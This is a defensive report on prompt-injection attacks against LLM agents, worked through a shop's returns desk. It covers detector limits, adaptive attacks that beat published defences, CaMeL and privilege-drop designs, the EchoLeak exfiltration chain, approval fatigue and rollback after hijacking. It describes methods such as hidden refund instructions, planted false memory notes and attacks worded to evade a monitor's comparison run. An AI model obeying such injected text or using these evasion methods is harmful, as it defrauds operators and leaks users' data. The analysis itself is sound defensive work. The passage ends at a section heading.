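The figure of eight in a million is probably an underestimate, because a search for known phrases can't count injections that avoid them. The same problem affects the finding that 54 templates account for 95% of cases. The finding still suggests that a phrase filter would catch many of today's careless injections. The rate for public web pages may be a poor guide to the shop's tickets, since people have a reason to attack a form that pays out money.

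### Why most alarms are false

Rare attacks make even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents a day, ten of them malicious, which is close to the rate on the web. The detector catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day it raises

- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alerts, and
- 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Only about one alert in 1,050 is real. In general, if *b* is the share of documents that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless documents that it flags, the chance that an alert is real is

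*tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *t*. Even a detector that caught all ten malicious documents would also raise 10,000 false alerts. At two minutes each, checking every alert would take 334 hours a day, or about 42 people working full time. The 5.7% false-alarm rate that Ramakrishnan and Balaji measured for their full set of defences would produce 57,000 false alerts. Staff would stop reading the alerts, or somebody would turn the detector off.

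Checking fewer things helps. Most documents lead only to an answer or a summary. Suppose only 5,000 of the million lead an agent to propose a consequential action, such as making a payment, deleting a file or sending data outside the company, and that these include all ten malicious documents. Checking those actions with the same error rates gives this result.

| What the company checks | Items checked | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Time to review |
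|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every document | 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 | 334 hours |
| Consequential actions only | 5,000 | 9.5 | 50 | 1 in 6 | 2 hours |

To do as well when checking every document, the detector would need to cut its false-alarm rate from one in 100 to one in 20,000. The check on actions might have a higher false-alarm rate, since payments and deletions can look suspicious even when legitimate. Even at 5%, though, it would raise only about 250 false alerts a day, which one or two people could handle.

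The shop should count saving a note as consequential, even though it seems harmless, because an attack like the hidden paragraph can plant a false note. It should therefore check writes to the notes as well as refunds.

### Making the model resist

Besides detecting injections, designers can try to make the model ignore them. One way is to mark untrusted text so the model can tell where it came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) introduced three versions of this. Delimiting puts markers around the text, datamarking puts a signal throughout it, and encoding rewrites it in a code the model can still read. In each case the developer also tells the model to treat the marked text as data and never as instructions.

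Google tried a version with its Gemini models, inserting a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. A phrase from the hidden paragraph might then reach the model as "supervis^or appro^ved". According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this made the model less likely to obey the email and mostly preserved its ability to summarise it. However, it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's wording, not by teaching the model whose text it was reading. An attacker who can experiment may find wording that still works when broken up.

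Another way is to train the model to rank instructions by source. In OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, the system's instructions rank first, then the developer's, then the user's, and instructions in tool results rank last. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. At the returns desk, the shop's rule that refunds need a photograph should outrank an instruction in a ticket to skip the photograph.

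Ranking instructions by source works only if the model identifies the source correctly, and role labels can't guarantee that. For example, the target model treated GPT-Red's fake reasoning as its own. Ranking also doesn't help with lies. If a customer falsely writes "I emailed the photographs last week", the message contains no instruction, so there is no conflict for the model to resolve.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

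Researchers had often tested such defences with a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack software that wasn't tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each of 12 published defences. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model.

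The automated attacks all repeat a cycle. A program proposes some attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. The researchers used three automated methods and one human one:

- Gradient-based attacks calculate from the model's internals which changes of wording should help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
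- Search keeps a population of attack texts, and a language model suggests variations on the most successful.
- More than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand in an online competition.

The original papers on most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero. The Meta SecAlign paper, for example, reported 2%, and the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. The attacks designed for each defence succeeded much more often.

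| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect attacks in text | Over 90% each |
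| PIGuard | Detects attacks in text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The two jailbreak defences did no better, with success rates of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

Many of the successful texts made the attacker's task look like part of the user's. One that beat prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a security step the agent had to complete before continuing. Repeating the user's request doesn't help in that case, because the agent treats the step as part of that request. The search beat MELON by adding a line that told any system only summarising the file to ignore the instructions. The agent then made the harmful call in the normal run but not in the comparison run.

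The researchers compared human competitors with the automated search on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the competitors, taken together, in all of them. The competitors found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting alone.

These rates don't measure how likely a single ticket is to get through. The researchers gave their attacks plenty of computing power and, in the tests of the detectors, gave the attacking program the detector's confidence score after each attempt, whereas a customer of the shop learns only whether the refund arrived. They argue that a security test should measure the defence and not the attacker's resources. That is right for deciding whether to rely on a defence alone, but weaker attackers also matter when deciding whether to install one at all. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.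 The shop should install a filter if it is cheap, but shouldn't raise its £50 refund cap because of it.

### Training against a learning attacker

Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image classifiers, in which training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the model during training gave some protection, and developers of language models have since adopted this approach.

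*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender together, starting from a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The defender carries out a task with tools while the attacker inserts text into the results. If one injection fails, the attacker can see what the defender did and write a better one later in the same task. The defender scores 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it without being hijacked, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The smaller penalty discourages the defender from staying safe by doing nothing. Each side also plays against older versions of its opponent, so the defender doesn't forget how to resist earlier attacks.

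The researchers then ran the trained attackers against two stronger models, kept the runs in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate them. Over 1,187 test cases, attack success fell from 41.3% for the original model to 0.2%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Most of the drop in attack success came from the imitation stage, since the rate was still 25.8% before it. A version trained only on fixed attacks let through 5% of fixed attacks but 31% of adaptive ones.

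The attacker in this test could change its wording in response to the defender, but it couldn't train further. Nasr and colleagues would allow an attacker to train further and spend heavily on it, so the 0.2% figure isn't yet comparable with those in their table.

OpenAI applied a similar method on a much larger scale with GPT-Red. The attacking model may alter one tool result or a few unimportant files, try its text on the defender, revise it and try again. It trains against many defenders at once so that it doesn't specialise in one. Wallace and colleagues report that it found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and succeeded in more scenarios than human attackers did in a 2025 competition. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, but the researchers still consider robustness "far from solved".

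### Resistance reported in system cards

AI laboratories publish some of their injection tests in system cards. An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, because attackers can usually try again.

OpenAI tests its models with attacks generated by GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 3.77% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% of direct ones, in which the attacker is the user. The rate for indirect injections fell to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan, which runs attack competitions, also tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. VentureBeat reports figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card.

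| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | 1 | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect injection | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
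| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The tests differ too much to compare the companies, and Opus 4.6 is several releases old. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong commentary, reports that those later Anthropic models resist indirect injection better. The setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

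The progress within each test is large. About one-eighteenth as many of OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded against Astra as against its predecessor, and that difference should matter to a shop choosing a model for its returns desk. But Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held before Astra's release, so nobody had designed them to defeat it, and in 8.5% of cases at least one of 15 attacks still worked.

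## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Some limits work even if nobody notices an attack, because the shop builds them in beforehand. The argument for relying on them starts from an old kind of flaw, the confused deputy, in which an attacker tricks a program into using powers that the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who is behind each request. A language model has no dependable way to check this, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

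He concludes that designers should focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software outside the model that applies the same rule every time. A designer can find the worst an injection could do by imagining handing the agent's tools to the attacker. If the owner can't accept the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

An attacker who hijacked the agent at a shop's returns desk would in effect be typing refund commands himself. He could empty the shop's account if the refund tool had no limits, but he could get back little more than his own money if the tool paid at most £50, only on his own orders and only to the card he used.

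### The case for better-trained models

The opposite view is that such limits matter less as models improve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. Without extra safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. If the shop's agent obeyed fewer than one malicious ticket in a thousand, the clerks' time spent on refund ceilings and approvals might cost more than the losses they prevented.

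These figures come from a company promoting its own product. Trajectory Labs also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the test. Even at a success rate of 0.09%, an attacker who sends 1,000 tickets has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

Better training makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't reduce the loss from each one, and it should still influence where the shop sets its limits. The £50 ceiling pays for itself only if attacks succeed at least about once every four years, so a shop that could show its model was hijacked less often would be right to raise it. That would be hard to show because the success rate depends on attackers the shop hasn't met yet. Wallace and colleagues also report that OpenAI's latest models already get near-perfect scores on the commonly used robustness tests,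 which leaves those tests little room to measure improvement. For now, better models are a reason to loosen some limits, but not to remove them.

### Dropping privileges to match the author

David C passes on a rule from a conversation on X between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that reads email from strangers should therefore have only tools that its owner would give a stranger.

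A customer who signs in to the shop's website can see her own orders, upload photographs and ask for a refund. She can't approve the refund, look up another customer's address or edit the shop's notes. Under the rule, the agent handling her ticket can't do these things either. The software opens only her record, so a hijacked agent can't steal other customers' addresses.

The rule also stops the agent from paying refunds, which is half its job. The shop can recover most of the benefit by moving the decision into ordinary software. The agent files a request in the customer's name, and a payment program issues the refund if the order exists, a photograph is on file, the classifier has classified the goods as damaged and the price is £50 or less. Any customer who meets those conditions is entitled to the money, so the agent isn't using a power that the customer lacks.

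If an agent reads text from several people, it should keep only the privileges that all of them have. A shop that uses such an agent also needs to store the author of each note, so that the agent doesn't later mistake an attacker's false note for one the shop wrote.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) implements the rule in software called Elba. Every piece of data has a label recording its source. When a program reads data with a lower label than its own, the program's label drops to match, and from then on Elba refuses any action that needs a higher one. Computer scientists have called this scheme a low-watermark policy since the 1970s.

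An agent is safer the earlier it gives up a power that an attacker could misuse. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its power to send messages. An injection in the email can make the agent send the secret before it reaches the last step. Giving up the power between the email and the secret protects the secret, but the injection can still make the agent send anything private that was already in its memory. To prevent both leaks, the agent has to give up the power before it reads the email.

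Dongol also proves a general result, with a computer-checked proof. The comparison is with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can learn nothing from it that he couldn't also learn from the reference agent. The theorem states that an agent is relatively secure if the software withdraws every tool an injection could call at the first untrusted read and never gives any of them back. It assumes that

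- the agent's plan exists before it reads anything untrusted,
- each injection triggers a single call,
- the moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on a secret or on what the software has blocked, and
- the attacker sees the contents and order of messages, but not their exact timing.

The theorem covers only leaks of private information. An agent could pay a false £900 refund and still count as relatively secure, because the refund reveals nothing private. An agent whose software blocks every call could also count as relatively secure, so Dongol advises measuring separately whether the agent can still do its work.

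### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a coarser test that a team can apply in one meeting. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

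An agent that needs all three must have supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

The returns agent has all three properties. It has to read tickets to do its job. Without customer records or the payment system, it could do little more than explain the returns policy. The practical choice is to restrict the third property, so that the agent prepares refunds and a clerk or the payment program decides whether to pay them.

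It is easy to miss that the payment system has to count as sensitive under the rule's second property. If the shop counted only private data, an agent that paid refunds without seeing any customer records would pass, and the hidden paragraph could still make it pay £900. Meta warns that the rule is meant for the most serious consequences of injection and doesn't replace least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs.

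Because the rule applies to one session at a time, a designer might split the job between two sessions. The first reads the ticket and fills in a form, and the second, which has the refund tool, starts fresh and sees only the form. This works if the form can't carry instructions. A free-text box headed "Reason for return" would let the hidden paragraph into the session that can issue refunds.

### How CaMeL works

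CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates the two jobs more strictly. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes that pattern as a privileged model that can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables, which the privileged model can pass around without seeing their contents.

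In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before anything untrusted arrives. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records the source of every value. Before each action, the interpreter checks those sources against a policy the developer wrote.

CaMeL trusts the user's request, but the user of the returns desk may be the attacker. The shop therefore has to supply the request itself, such as "Process ticket 812 under the returns rules", and treat everything the customer wrote as untrusted data. The privileged model might then write this program:

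```
ticket   = read_ticket(812)
order_no = quarantined_model("Which order is this about?", ticket)
order    = look_up_order(order_no)
photo    = get_photo(ticket)
if classifier(photo) == "damaged":
    refund(order.number, order.price, order.card)
```

Suppose the customer bought a £38 vase on order 4417, and the ticket contains the hidden paragraph demanding £900.

1. The interpreter fetches the ticket and labels its text as the customer's.
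2. The quarantined model reads the whole ticket and falls for the hidden paragraph. It has no refund tool, and the program accepts only an order number from it. The worst it can do is return the wrong number. The interpreter labels the number as the customer's too.
3. The interpreter looks up order 4417. It labels the price and card as coming from the shop's database, and also records that a number from the customer selected them.
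4. The classifier judges the photograph, and suppose it finds damage.
5. Before paying, the interpreter checks the policy. The order must belong to the customer who sent the ticket, the amount and card must come from that order's record, and the amount must not exceed £50. The call passes, and the customer gets £38 on the original card.

The £900 never enters the program, because the privileged model didn't use the quarantined model to get the refund amount. If it had carelessly done so, the amount might have been £900, but that value would have had the customer's label and the interpreter would have blocked the payment. The attacker's false note also fails, because no line of the program saves notes.

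### What CaMeL guarantees, and at what cost

Untrusted text can't add an action to the plan, and a value from a forbidden source can't reach an action that the policy protects. Both guarantees hold even if the quarantined model follows every injected instruction, so they don't depend on how that model was trained.

CaMeL's protections depend on the policy. If the developer forgot to require that the order belong to the customer, a wrong order number could trigger a refund on somebody else's purchase. CaMeL also doesn't check whether the information it receives is true. A customer who sends an altered photograph of an intact vase will get £38, because the program pays whenever the classifier reports damage. The attacker has only chosen which branch the program takes, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. That paper extends the design to agents that operate a computer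 through its screen, and tests extra defences against branch steering. An injection could also change the text of a reply to the customer if the program had the quarantined model draft it.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much work CaMeL can still do by comparing it with Elba on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, a test set of office chores with injections planted in the data. Both systems can run with their policies switched off. This table gives the number of tasks completed, out of 21, without an attack.

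| Model | CaMeL, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | Elba, policies on | Elba, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 16 | 9 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 5 | 17 | 10 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 13 | 8 | 14 |

Across the four models, CaMeL completed 73% of tasks without its policies and 24% with them. CaMeL keeps its two models apart in both cases, so the drop comes from the policies alone. Zhou and colleagues didn't test an agent with no defence, so their results don't show how much CaMeL as a whole reduces task completion. They were also comparing CaMeL with their own system, on only 21 tasks.

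The shop would probably lose less. A plan written in advance fails when the next step depends on what a message says, but the steps of a refund are nearly always the same. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise expect little loss for an email and calendar assistant, whose choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL's approach of writing a program is one of six patterns in the same paper. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They differ in how much freedom they leave the agent.

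| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Possible use at the returns desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pick any action on the list | Sending a return label or passing the ticket to a clerk |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into those calls | Looking up an order, then drafting a reply |
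| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Corrupt the answer about his own document | Sorting the day's tickets by type |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the text, and the planning model handles its answers unseen | Corrupt those answers | Finding the order number in a ticket |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values in the program | Processing a refund |
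| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's words once the model has turned them into a query | Influence the query | Answering questions about deliveries |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse a furniture retailer's support chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders, a case much like the returns desk. One design uses a classifier to reject questions that aren't about furniture. An attacker can get around it by asking about a sofa and adding an unrelated request to the same message, since the classifier gives only one verdict for both. The researchers find the action selector and context minimisation more promising. Customers could also take the chatbot's actions themselves on the website, so the chatbot already follows the privilege-drop rule.

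The action selector would suit most of the shop's tickets. It is the easiest of the six to build and check, and a customer who tricks the agent into sending a return label gains nothing. The shop could reserve the CaMeL-style program for refunds, where the extra work is worthwhile.

### Information-flow control after CaMeL

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and where it may go. FIDES, another system from 2025, labels each piece of content by how far to trust it and how secret it is, and checks the labels before every tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's secrecy guarantee does not cover cases where secret data decides what the program does next. Suppose the agent sends a stranger one stock reply if a customer's account is overdue and a different one if it isn't. The stranger learns whether the customer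 owes money, even though neither reply contains any account data.

*The LLMbda Calculus* defines a small programming language for agents that labels every part of a program, and proves a stronger property, noninterference, which requires that nothing an attacker sees depend on a secret. Dongol considers this too strict for useful agents. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its owner is free, which noninterference would forbid. Relative security allows the disclosure because the reference agent would make it too.

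Unlike CaMeL, Elba lets the agent change its plan after reading something. The agent writes a program in Haskell, and a type checker rejects the program before it runs if it could break certain rules. Other rules apply as it runs. The program can pass what it finds to a new model call, which writes the next program with the lower privileges that the new data requires. With policies on, Elba completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL but took about three times as long to run.

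Both systems resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's attacks with policies on or off, so that test could not show whether the policies helped. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case: whenever a model call read an injection, they replaced its task with the attacker's instructions. Over 735 runs for each model, 16% to 42% of injections succeeded with the policies off. None succeeded with them on, but the agent completed only 40% to 48% of its tasks, compared with 67% to 76% with them off. This is good evidence that limits outside the model still matter for models that pass the standard tests.

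### Credentials and sandboxes

A shop that can't rebuild its agent around labels can still restrict what the agent can access. Under least privilege, the shop would give the returns agent a tool that refunds one order, instead of general access to the payment company's system, and would let it read the policy store but not change it.

The credentials behind those tools should be short-lived. If a hijacked agent emails out a permanent password for the refund service, the attacker can use it from anywhere until someone changes it. If the software instead issues a fresh token for each ticket, valid for one order and ten minutes, a stolen token is of little use. It is better still if the agent never sees the token. The security company Sophos describes a tool called nono that keeps credentials out of the agent process's memory and uses the operating system's core to block access to sensitive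 files.

The open-source agent OpenClaw can run each session's tools in a separate, sandboxed container, but users have to switch this on. Its documentation warns that the container is "not a perfect security boundary". Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that every new capability needs its own configuration. A sandbox also can't make a permitted tool safe, so if the refund tool works from inside it, a hijacked agent can still pay refunds.

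Checking the text of commands against a list of forbidden ones is a weaker substitute. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in Claude Code that let users' agents get past such a list by joining two commands, because the software checked only the first.

### Network access and EchoLeak

A hijacked agent can steal data only if it can send the data out, and designers can overlook some of the routes. Researchers at Aim Security found an overlooked route in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's email and files, and named the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts.

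1. The attacker emails an employee. The email contains instructions to collect confidential information, phrased as an ordinary request to the reader so that Microsoft's injection classifier doesn't flag it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files and follows the instructions.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the stolen data. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
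4. The employee's screen tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to click on anything.

The browser's content security policy, a list of sites from which a page may load material, should have blocked the last step. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address on request. The attacker had the image load through that service, which passed the data on.

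Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in May, before it became public. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it.

A stricter list would have stopped the leak if it had excluded every service that forwards requests elsewhere. Checking that an address belonged to Microsoft wasn't enough. Refusing to load any images in Copilot's answers would have been simpler. Reddy and Gujral rate such restrictions as effective against the final step, though they ran no tests.

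They also suggest keeping outside email out of answers about internal projects, which would have kept Copilot from reading the instructions. The privilege-drop rule leads to the same result, because a stranger who writes to an employee has no right to read the company's files. The Rule of Two might not have helped. Copilot could communicate externally because the chat window loaded images, but a designer could have missed this and approved the system because Copilot couldn't send email.

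The returns agent has the same weakness if it writes its replies as formatted emails, since a hijacked agent could put a customer's address in an image link. The shop can prevent this by sending replies as plain text and removing web addresses it doesn't recognise.

### Spending caps

An attacker who tells a plausible lie may get past all these controls, because his request looks like an honest one. A spending cap still limits the loss. Besides capping the size of each refund and the hourly rate, the shop can cap the total refunded on each order at the order's price. The attacker would then have to spend £900 before he could claim £900 back.

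If the shop caps refunds at 20 an hour and an attacker uses all 20, honest customers can't get refunds. The shop can keep the cap without turning anyone away by passing further requests to a clerk.

### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve important actions can fail if the approval isn't tied to a specific action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user called Alice approves a reply to an email, and her approval unlocks the sending tool for one message. An injection takes effect before the reply goes out, and the agent uses the approval to send her private data instead. The software then blocks Alice's real reply because the approval has already been used. At the returns desk, a clerk's approval should cover one order, one amount and one card, and the payment program should reject anything else.

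People also approve things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. The rate was still 32% without the most innocent one, a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

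Two alternatives did no better. In one, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven, and participants approved 46% of them. In the other, participants set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. The study involved no attacker and no real money, so people might be more careful at work.

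Anthropic's evidence suggests that people often approve dangerous commands when asked for permission. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, though most of these are probably harmless. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, but the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

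Many users stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file could contain any code.

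These results are a reason to ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of individual prompts but 39% of the plans it proposes. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. The returns desk has an advantage because its clerks see only claims above £50, about 30 a day, and have five minutes for each. They should see the photograph, the order record and the exact payment, taken directly from the shop's database. A summary by the agent would do more harm than good, since a hijacked agent would write a convincing one.

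Even so, the shop shouldn't treat a clerk's approval as a hard limit. If five injected claims for £900 each reached the clerks, and they approved 40%, as Yan's participants did, the shop would lose £1,800 on average. The payment program should therefore also have a daily ceiling on approved refunds, set a little above the usual total.

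## Undoing what a hijacked agent has done

Limits on an agent reduce the damage from an attack, but somebody still has to repair the damage that remains. Suppose the hidden paragraph hijacks the agent at the returns desk. Over 54 minutes the agent pays the attacker 18 refunds of £50, saves a note saying that he never has to send photographs, and emails him another customer's address. A clerk then finds the ticket and deletes it. The attacker still has the money and the address, and the agent will still follow the note when he makes his next claim.

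Researchers have studied how to undo a hijacked agent's actions much less than how to prevent attacks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counts 452 safeguards in the literature, of which 14 correct damaged state and two deal with recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and finds a rollback mechanism, a way to return to an earlier state, in only 27.

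### Where the effects remain

A rollback can restore one part of a system and miss another. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) maps the places where an agent's software keeps state. At the returns desk, the attack can leave effects in five places.

| Place | What the attack leaves there | How the shop restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The hidden paragraph, and the agent's replies and reasoning based on it | Cut the prompt and the saved transcript back to a point before the ticket |
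| Stored memory | The false note, and later notes based on it | Return to a clean copy, or trace and remove the false entries |
| Files and processes | An altered reply template, or a script that is still running | Return to a saved copy of the files and processes |
| Cached model state | Numbers that the model computed from the paragraph and the server kept | Rebuild the cache from the cleaned conversation |
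| Other organisations' systems | Refunds at the payment company, an email in the attacker's inbox | Request a reversal or send a correction |

The saved transcript is easy to overlook. Software that shortens long conversations often keeps the full text elsewhere and reloads parts of it on demand, so a paragraph cut from the prompt can come back. Shah and Kathrotia also advise keeping approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent can't change. If the shop rolled back the log with everything else, it would lose its record of the 18 payments.

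How much the shop must restore depends on what the agent did while hijacked. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) note in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* that rolling back the conversation is enough if the agent only read things and the cause is gone. If the malicious text is still in a mailbox or document store, the restarted agent will read it again, so the shop has to quarantine the ticket first. If the agent changed anything, someone must also deal with each change. Their software rolls back only when the agent made no changes, and otherwise calls in a person.

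### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built software that saves an agent's conversation and working files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint, writes a summary of what went wrong, and continues from there with the summary added to its conversation. The researchers tested the software with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, then removed its parts one at a time.

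| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Rewinds the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |
| Rewinds the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Rewinds both but keeps no summary | 51.2% |

Rewinding only the conversation was worse than never rewinding, probably because the conversation then no longer matched the agent's files. The researchers also tried to rescue 50 runs that had already failed. Rewinding rescued 30%, and carrying on from the point of failure rescued 8%.

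AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves running programs as well as files, and can undo changes to a remote database. A program between the agent and the database rewrites each change so that the database first saves the old rows. To roll back, Planarian reverses the changes, starting with the latest. It blocks any request that it can't reverse. Planarian added 1% to completion time on nine system administration tasks and 3% on 50 database tasks. A simpler method that saved a full copy each time added 20% on the administration tasks.

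Planarian's guarantee assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, but clerks and customers constantly change the shop's order database. If a clerk corrected an order after the hijacked agent altered it, restoring the old row would erase the correction. The shop should therefore restore a row automatically only if it still contains exactly what the agent wrote, and have a clerk handle the rest.

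### Ordinary errors and attacks

Neither team tested its system under attack. Their agents made ordinary mistakes, such as running a program with a wrong setting that overwrote its source files. Even for ordinary failures, restoring a checkpoint is often not enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs in detail. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that a restored agent would have repeated.

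AgentRewind relies on the agent to decide when and how far to rewind, but a hijacked agent may never rewind, or may choose a checkpoint that already contains the attacker's text. The summary is also risky, because the agent writes it just after reading the injection and may copy the attacker's instruction into the clean conversation. After an attack, a person or separate software should choose the checkpoint, following the shop's rules for incidents, and the agent shouldn't write the summary.

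The attack may also have started earlier than anyone thinks. An attacker can plant a false note through a harmless-looking ticket in March and not use the note until May. Restoring a checkpoint from the day before the first false refund would then restore the note too.

### Staging and compensation

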